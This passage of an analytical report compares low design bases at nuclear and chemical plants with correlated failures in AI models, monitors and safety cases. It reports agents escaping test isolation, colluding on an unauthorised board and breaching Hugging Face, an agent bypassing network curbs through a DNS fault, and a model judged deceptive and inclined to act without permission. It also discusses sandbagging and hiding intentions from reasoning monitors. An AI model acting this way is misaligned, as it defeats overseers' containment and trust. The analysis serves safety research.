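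Still, the small number of known frauds is weak evidence that fraud is rare, since the regulator did not discover Chubu's manipulation for about 13 years. Regulators could look for other cases by checking whether submitted values cluster just below a limit.

### Which explanation fits which case

Fort Calhoun is not in the table because its design flood was high enough and only its protection fell short.

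| Case | Best-fitting explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, original licence | Short records | Why TEPCO did not consider earthquakes known elsewhere |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2002–2011 | Scientific disagreement, with a dependent regulator | Why TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher figures |
| Le Blayais | A national rule that left out waves | Why EDF postponed raising the dyke |
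| Oconee | Reliance on the terms of the licence | Whether cost also influenced Duke |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna | Science that improved after the design | Why TEPCO kept a finding about a fault from the public |
| Hamaoka | Deliberate distortion | What an honest calculation would have shown |
| Arkema Crosby | Short memories and a policy that did not require a flood scenario | Why nobody used the 2007 flood map |
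| Buncefield | A standard method that underestimated explosions | Why earlier explosions did not prompt a test of the method |

Cost is not the best-supported explanation for any case, because the evidence shows delays but seldom the operator's reasons for them. It may well have contributed to several cases.

### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

After an accident, investigators search for warnings and usually find some. Acton and Hibbs admit that such "red flags" are much easier to spot with hindsight, and that the important studies are hard to pick out from a stream of geophysical research.

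The American flood reviews show that the existence of a warning may prove little. At 54 of about 60 plants, at least one recalculated flood hazard exceeded the design. If a plant chosen at random from all of them flooded, there would be about a 90 percent chance that investigators would find a higher estimate on file, even if the estimates were useless for predicting which plant would flood. To judge the value of warnings, researchers also have to count those at plants that did not flood.

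Some hazard estimates prove too high, but inquiries usually follow floods, so these errors are less likely to be examined. A period without floods does not show that a warning was wrong. If a flood overtops a wall once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that none will do so in the next 20 years is 98 percent. People may forget a correct warning in that time.

### What would show that design bases are often low

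One test is to count how often natural events exceed design bases. Acton and Hibbs list four plants besides Fukushima Daiichi where this happened between December 1999 and August 2011: Le Blayais, Madras in India, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna. Suppose that 200 nuclear sites operated throughout those 12 years, each with an annual chance of one in 10,000 of exceeding its design flood and the same chance for its design earthquake. The expected number of events is

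200 × 12 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.48

so five is about ten times as many as expected. The number of sites is only a round figure, and the list may be incomplete. Many of these plants are also older than the one-in-10,000 target. The comparison therefore suggests that older design bases fall short of modern standards, but not that the designers missed their own targets.

Exceeding the design basis need not cause an accident. All the operating reactors at the other four plants shut down safely, and Acton and Hibbs infer that safety margins are probably sufficient for most such events. But four cases are not many, and some were earthquakes, for which plants usually have more margin than for floods.

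A better test would start with a random sample of sites. Independent analysts who did not know the design values would calculate the hazard at each site for the frequency its designers had intended. If errors were unbiased and designers had added no margin, about half the design values would fall below the new estimates. A share well above half would be good evidence that design bases are often too low. Researchers could also record how far each plant falls short and whether its safety margin covers the difference.

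### How accidents are explained away

An explanation of one accident can wrongly reassure people about other plants. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, identifies four arguments that experts and commentators use to protect the credibility of nuclear risk assessments after an accident:

- **Interpretive defence:** The assessment did not fail, because the event was beyond the design basis.
- **Relevance defence:** The failure was peculiar to Japan or to an old type of reactor.
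- **Compliance defence:** The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules.
- **Redemption defence:** The assessment was wrong, but experts have corrected it.

Downer grants that each explanation contains some truth but thinks none of them restores the credibility of the calculations. Choosing the design basis is part of the assessment, so setting it too low is an error in the assessment. American authorities had approved the same reactor design. People will always break some rules, and an assessment should allow for this. Other errors may remain after one is corrected.

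He cites both Acton and Hibbs and the Diet's commission as examples of the compliance defence. This criticism applies more to the reassurance about other countries' assessments than to the causal account. Acton and Hibbs may be right that TEPCO and its regulator neglected good practice, but that doesn't make assessments in other countries reliable, since organisations there neglect it too.

Assessors could include the possibility of a wrong hazard estimate in their figures. The French manufacturer Areva claimed that core damage in its EPR reactor would occur about once in 1.6 million years. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that a hazard estimate behind such a claim is badly wrong, and that the reactor would then suffer core damage once in 1,000 years. That possibility alone adds a one in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, 16 times the claimed figure.

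The historical record also suggests that risk assessments have been too optimistic. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. A common figure before 2011 was one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years. By Acton and Hibbs' figures, there had been three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. If the common figure had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about one in 2,000. But two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, did not involve natural hazards, so this is evidence about risk assessments in general, not design bases in particular.

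### The case against upgrading to every new estimate

Even honest estimates vary, and the highest is usually too high. If ten teams estimate the height of the same flood, each with a random error of about 20 percent, the highest estimate will on average be about 31 percent above the true value. An operator that had to build for the highest published estimate would therefore tend to overbuild, and to overbuild more as further estimates were published.

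Money spent on one hazard is unavailable for others. An official at Japan's former regulator said that much of the agency's funding had gone to earthquake safety and that tsunamis had been neglected as a result. Haste can also distort decisions. Soon after the Fukushima accident, the regulator ordered coastal plants to build walls at least 15 metres high, and Chubu chose 18 metres for Hamaoka. Japanese experts told Acton and Hibbs that both decisions resulted from political pressure rather than a scientific assessment of each site. A uniform height is likely to be excessive at some plants and could be too low at others.

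A rule that required companies to build for every trial result might discourage them from running voluntary calculations, such as TEPCO's in 2008.

These reasons justify not raising a wall after every new paper, but they do much less to justify doing nothing. A regulator could require the operator to explain how much weight it gives a new estimate, take inexpensive precautions at once, and set a date for deciding on larger works. Small measures can matter a great deal. At Tokai Daini in 2011, workers had already sealed the gaps around the pipes in one pump pit, which stayed dry. The one generator that the plant lost depended on the other pit, where they had not yet sealed the gaps.

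## Shared causes of failure in large AI deployments

Copies of an AI model are identical, unlike two generators of the same make, which differ a little in age and wear. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots and coding tools, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a vast amount of text. A company can use the same weights in a customer-service agent, a code reviewer and a fraud detector, and all three will then share any blind spot that training left in the model.

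*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes algorithmic monoculture as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. This produces correlated error, in which models, or copies of one model, fail together more often than they would by chance.

### What AI products have in common

The coupling factors found in industrial plants have close counterparts in AI.

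| What the products share | How one cause could affect them all | Whether a second provider helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One misleading input fools every copy | Yes, if its model has different weights |
| Training data | Models learn the same errors or planted falsehoods | Only partly, since developers use much of the same public text |
| Cloud service | An outage stops every product that runs there | Only if the provider uses another cloud |
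| Update channel | A faulty update reaches every customer at once | Yes |
| Safety filter | A harmful request that the filter misses gets through everywhere | Only if the provider uses another filter |
| Test contractor | A gap in the tests leaves the same fault in several models | Only if someone else tests the second model |

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for over 80 percent of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60 percent of the computing services that AI agents run on. The lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, which benefits if customers take such risks seriously.

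They also describe two far-reaching faults. Security researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer records through every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions.

The harm from a shared fault depends on how tightly coupled the use is. If a model drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting, the clerk has time to notice a mistake and can write the letter without the model. An agent that trades shares or changes computer settings may act thousands of times before anyone checks what it has done.

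### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest precedent comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The risk analysts at Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

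According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 input values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests had not depended on the 21st value, and the update passed the company's automatic checker partly because the checker was also wrongly designed for 21.

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. If the crashes had struck at random, the chance of a company losing both its main server and its backup would have been below one in 10,000. But a company that buys Falcon usually installs it on most of its machines, so the main server and the backup could easily crash together. Mac and Linux computers kept working. Some customers had stayed one version behind as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of update.

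Recovery took days because staff had to repair many computers by hand. An AI provider that runs a model on its own servers can restore the old version for everyone much faster, but this does not undo what agents did in the meantime. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages so a fault shows up on a few machines first, and AI providers can do the same.

### How often models make the same mistakes

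In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to count how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

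More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Such a correction matters because two good models often agree simply by both being right. If two independent models are each right on 90 percent of questions, both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. The basic measure is

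(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A result of 0 means the models agree no more than independence predicts, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues' version also considers which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option. They compared 130 models, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their study covers only multiple-choice questions and does not establish the cause.

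*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the fair objection that measured excess agreement depends on the baseline, and that two models can exceed the usual baseline merely because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain their whole trend.

Joint failures matter to a safety case whatever their cause. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty between inputs were enough on their own to produce them. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model with different training may avoid a mistake that came from the first model's data but may still fail on a question that is hard for every model.

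Correlated errors also make models less reliable as checks on one another. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected from random, independent rankings. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

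### Why changing provider may not restore independence

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, the ancestry of the weights, the training procedure, the surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard that they check against. A customer who worries about one model's blind spots can buy a second model from another company. According to Ghanem, this changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry of the weights, but the other four can stay the same.

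Kim and colleagues' figures only partly support this. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design mattered more, adding about 7 and 8 points respectively. But even two average models with different makers and designs gave the same wrong answer roughly 40 percent of the time. One Helm pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

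In September 2026 two studies added evidence from newer models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained correlated more strongly between more capable models. Having the same provider made no detectable difference to the correlation, but 21 pairs of models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

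If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the average of *N* models has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Like the common-cause term in the beta-factor model, the first term does not shrink as *N* grows. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so adding similar models could at most roughly halve the variance.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the signal of the share's fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the models to trade on the lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. This result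 partly reflects how readily the models follow instructions in their input. Each simulated market used a single model family, so the simulations do not show how much a mixture would have helped.

The other September study found that some differences between models do reduce joint failure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in 703 pairs. They ran the models' answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program, which can store two texts in less space if they share patterns. Pairs with fewer shared patterns made the same mistakes less often on a separate set of ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. The excess of shared mistakes over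 chance was about half as large in the most different pairs as in the most similar. A buyer could therefore learn more about the risk of joint failure by measuring how two models differ than by checking who made them.

Training a new model on the same data may avoid a mistake caused by random choices during training, but Cohen and colleagues show mathematically that every run can fail if the data lack the necessary examples. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, a random dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing none of that type, in which case no model trained on it can learn that type from it. With 7,000 cases, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

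### A writer, a reviewer and a monitor

The beta-factor model gives a sense of how much shared errors could matter. In this illustration, one model writes software, a second reviews it and a third monitors it in use. Each misses 5 percent of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss

0.05³ = 0.000125

of the faults, or 125 per million. With a beta factor of 0.2, they miss

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)³ ≈ 0.01006

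or about 10,000 per million, 80 times as many.

| Checks | Faults that all of them miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Three independent models | 125 |
| Three models, β = 0.05 | 2,607 |
| Three models, β = 0.2 | 10,064 |
| Four models, β = 0.2 | 10,003 |
| Three models, β = 0.2, and an independent tool that misses half of all faults | 5,032 |

Adding a fourth model hardly reduces the number of missed faults, but adding a crude tool halves it if the tool is independent. Ghanem suggests that program analysers, which apply fixed rules, and mathematical proofs can provide this independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Neither would detect errors in the specification.

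The beta factor of 0.2 is an assumption. Ghanem calls the claim that AI systems in three such roles fail together a hypothesis that researchers have not yet tested directly. To test it for two of the roles, he proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own faults by its miss rate on faults from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. With the figures above, the reviewer would miss about 23 percent of the writer's faults and 5 percent of the others, a ratio of 4.6. A company could run this test before counting the reviewer as a separate safeguard.

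### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that in July 2026 its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

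This looks like a common-cause cascade, though the published figures don't show how much came from shared causes and how much from agents influencing each other. The agents shared a developer and a test, so many could have attempted the same thing without any contact. The message board then let one agent's actions influence the others. Counting the 1,200 agents as separate would have meant relying on their isolation, which failed. But about 500 agents did not join, so the shared conditions did not determine what every agent did. The alpha-factor model, which allows for partial failures, would describe this better than a beta-factor model.

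Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were misconfigured. Because three models were involved, a shared fault in the test setup is at least as plausible a cause as a peculiarity of any one model.

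Developers can also use the same companies to test their models. Irregular, a security firm, has run hacking tests for several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared contractor is a coupling factor, but it becomes part of a common cause only if the same error, such as a faulty template for isolating tests, contributed to more than one incident. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, but that does not establish a shared error or link the tests to the Hugging Face breach. An investigator would have to find out who built each test environment, compare the faults, and determine whether correcting one would have prevented the others.

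A contractor's mistake is also unlikely to explain an incident at OpenAI in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got around network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. A more general shared cause fits all these events: developers relied on isolation that their agents could get past. That resemblance is a good reason to test isolation at every developer, but it does not show that the incidents had a common technical fault.

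### Reasons to expect less correlated failure

Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready, and that each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways. This protects well against an outage but less well against a mistake that both models make, because developers get no signal to switch. Switching to backups can also overload the remaining providers. If three providers of equal size serve the whole market and one stops, the other two each need 50 percent more capacity, and without it they may fail in turn.

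Developers also repair faults quickly. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that researchers had found most documented weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale, and that attacks able to affect nearly all AI agents existed only as demonstrations. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which limits how long a hidden fault can last. But each update sent through a shared channel can spread a new fault, as CrowdStrike's routine security update did. Insurers remain cautious, and they limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and may exclude large outages at model providers.

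Human judgement may be another buffer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure probably overstates their shared bias, because the paper calculates error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

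Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasts on 179 questions that people were forecasting on the website Metaculus both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their general movement towards the truth could explain the shift. However, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus also attracts unusually skilled forecasters, and people with less experience may rely more on AI answers.

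Much of the evidence for system-wide harm comes from simulations, including simulations of the share and job markets. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse" among six ways groups of agents can fail, and warn that tests of single agents may miss it. They say simulation may be the best tool available before deployment, but caution that simplified settings and short runs may not predict real behaviour. They suggest multiplying simulated failure rates by a safety factor, which should be larger for complex deployments. The size of that factor is still a matter of judgement.

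## Independence claims and design assumptions in AI safety cases

A developer that relies on several safeguards has to judge how likely they are to fail together, and a safety case is the natural place to state and defend that judgement. AI companies have only recently started using safety cases, and most published examples are sketches for hypothetical models.

### Safety cases for AI so far

Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. The simplest is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's *Three Sketches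 of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined arguments for an imagined model, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since written safety case templates.

OpenAI took up safety cases after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

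Some of the September guidelines would make safeguards less dependent on one another. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, a model could learn to leave its intentions out, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss them. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise, its faults could spread to models that look unrelated.

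OpenAI would also give several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, a veto over each training run. The vetoes help most if the managers have different sources of information. If they all rely on the same test results, their agreement adds little assurance, as with the three organisations that approved the Nimrod.

### What established industries would expect

In March 2026, before OpenAI published its guidelines, Feakins and colleagues compared AI safety cases with those of older industries. They mainly criticised the AI versions for starting too late. In most of them, developers argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. An AI safety case should therefore cover the choice of training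 data and methods, the deployment, and monitoring until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues also find that AI developers lack the supporting routines used in other industries. There, a hazard log tracks each hazard and the work to reduce it, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and standards help determine the safety requirements. AI developers publish test results and descriptions of risks, which could feed a hazard log, but they have few agreed standards.

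In one published safety case template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. That argument is where an author would have to defend any claim that two safeguards fail independently.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism, since they start during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. The company's November post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The two reviews come closer to a safety case for a system's whole life, although separate reviews can miss connections between stages. Feakins and colleagues raise that objection to an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case".

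Their own example carries a similar risk. It has one branch for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and another for the ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A deceptive model could deliberately do badly on the weapons tests, so a failure in the first branch would undermine the evidence in the second. Anthropic's sketches assume that developers cannot rule out such deliberate underperformance.

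### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They considered each technique under seven conditions and judged whether it would have a non-negligible chance of failing. They relied on published research and their own reasoning, and ran no experiments. The conditions are:

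- **Cost:** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** Models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
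- **Evaluation:** Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates the answers by written principles | All except cost |
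| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception and generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and training passes the combined skill to a stronger one | Cost and generalisation |
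| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, with capability and collusion unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions, which Dung and Mai attribute largely to the standard training process all three use. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering share only that condition, so combining them looks promising in theory. However, Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system that uses debate, and the two techniques may not work together.

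Dung and Mai's classification is rough. Their table marks iterated amplification as not susceptible to deception or collusion, but they warn in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and other researchers could reasonably fill in some of the cells differently.

To show the effect of shared causes of failure, Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Most real combinations probably lie in between. For example, the techniques might fail only when a shared condition is present, and fail independently of one another when it is.

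| Chance of the shared condition | Chance that each technique then fails | All three of three fail | All ten of ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 20 million |
| 20% | 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Each technique fails in 10 percent of cases in every row. If the techniques share a condition, the top row is ruled out, but a developer still can't tell which of the lower rows is right. The developer therefore cannot multiply the techniques' failure probabilities to get the probability that they all fail, and cannot calculate it from the paper either. Dung and Mai recommend often favouring techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over techniques that fail less often.

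Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm a misaligned model can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards: alignment, monitoring and security. Dung and Mai's analysis is a good reason not to count several alignment techniques as separate barriers, but it is weak evidence about whether monitoring and security would fail at the same time.

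A deceptive model could defeat two of the three safeguards by passing alignment tests and keeping its plans out of the reasoning that monitors read. A network with no internet connection would still contain it. But OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If related models write the defences, watch the agents and grade the training, all three safeguards could share blind spots.

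### The design basis of an AI safety case

The AI counterpart of a design basis is the set of conditions under which the safety argument is supposed to hold. These include at least the model's capability, the attacker, task length, the number of agents and how isolated the agents are. Developers have stated assumptions about all five, but in separate documents about different systems. For long tasks, for example, OpenAI uses a monitor that examines an agent's entire sequence of actions and can pause the session.

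| Part | A documented assumption | What could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Anthropic's sketches assume that developers cannot rule out a catastrophic ability in at least one field | A dangerous ability in a field that nobody tested |
| Attacker | OpenAI tests its containment against its own strongest models | A stronger model trained later |
| Task length | OpenAI's monitor covers one whole session | A plan spread over several sessions |
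| Number of agents | OpenAI's test attackers work in teams | A much larger group than the teams in the tests |
| Isolation | OpenAI's network design allows for a single compromised program or service | One fault that opens several boundaries at once |

OpenAI described its network design on 18 August 2026, while it was still introducing the new controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that an agent in a training run on 20 September bypassed the company's network restrictions through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. That one misconfiguration was apparently enough to get past the restrictions, although the new controls may not yet have fully covered the run. By November, OpenAI held that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

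A safety case should also state how fast people can respond. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could continue for an hour. By November, the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay came before the order. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which would shorten the delay.

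### How far the industrial pattern applies

The cases of nuclear plants with low design bases suggest an argument that AI safety cases will also assume too little. It has four premises:

1. Published estimates of the hazard exceed what the safety case assumes.
2. Raising the assumption is expensive.
3. Competition penalises a developer that stops to do so.
4. The developer itself produces the estimate.

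There is little evidence that published estimates exceed the design assumptions. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development as well as after release. This is a general judgement by a body that tests frontier models. At Oconee, a reviewer could compare the height of the wall with Duke's flood estimate, but nobody can make such a comparison for an AI system until its developer states the assumption in terms that outsiders can measure.

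OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company with a fixed supply of computers could do about a sixth less work if it monitored everything. OpenAI also reports that its stronger isolation caused great expense and delays to research.

Competition appears in the companies' own policies. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. An essay published by OpenAI commits the company to hold off further scaling on its own when needed, but calls for broader interventions. The essay argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build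 more capable AI* (2026). Chubu was under pressure to restart Hamaoka, but it did not face a rival about to open a better reactor nearby.

Developers also produce most of the estimates. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The law has begun to limit this freedom. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the European Union's AI Act and an American law on frontier AI. But OpenAI still does the assessment itself, as Chubu did when it estimated its own ground motion.

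#### Anthropic's policy revision

Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an "affirmative case" that would identify the risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The company revised its policy in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

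The revision fits the premise about competition. However, Anthropic changed its planned response to a hazard without changing its estimate of the hazard. An operator in the same position would accept the higher flood estimate but make building the new wall depend on what other operators did. The new policy also provides for published risk reports, which, if candid, could let outsiders see a gap that the company has chosen not to close.

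#### OpenAI's ratings, pauses and shelved release

OpenAI's record in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence against the argument. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, December 2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could reach the High level. SC Media reported that this assumption applied to cybersecurity and to all future models. OpenAI was therefore planning for the higher hazard estimate before the evidence for it was settled.

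On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and applied stricter monitoring, about four weeks before its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and held back a larger run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that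 the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission.

These decisions show that a developer can act on a high estimate despite competition. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and most followed an incident, as EDF's flood protection followed the flood at Le Blayais. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users. The precautionary ratings are stronger evidence than the pauses because OpenAI adopted the first of them months before the breach. Since the comparison covers only two companies, the industrial pattern is a plausible risk for AI developers but not an established tendency.

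### Where the comparison weakens

AI has no hazard curve. An engineer can estimate how often a river exceeds six metres, but nobody has a comparable record of how often models exceed a given level of capability, and that frequency depends partly on what developers decide to train. The American policy proposal would create a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The scale would rank models and specify safeguards, but it would not provide those frequencies.

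Floods do not look for the lowest door, whereas an attacker or an AI agent may keep searching until it finds one. Suppose that an agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap in its isolation. If 1,200 agents each search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. If that agent can tell the others, they no longer need to find the gap themselves. A test with a single agent could thus pass 999 times in 1,000 and still be a poor guide to the danger from a large group.

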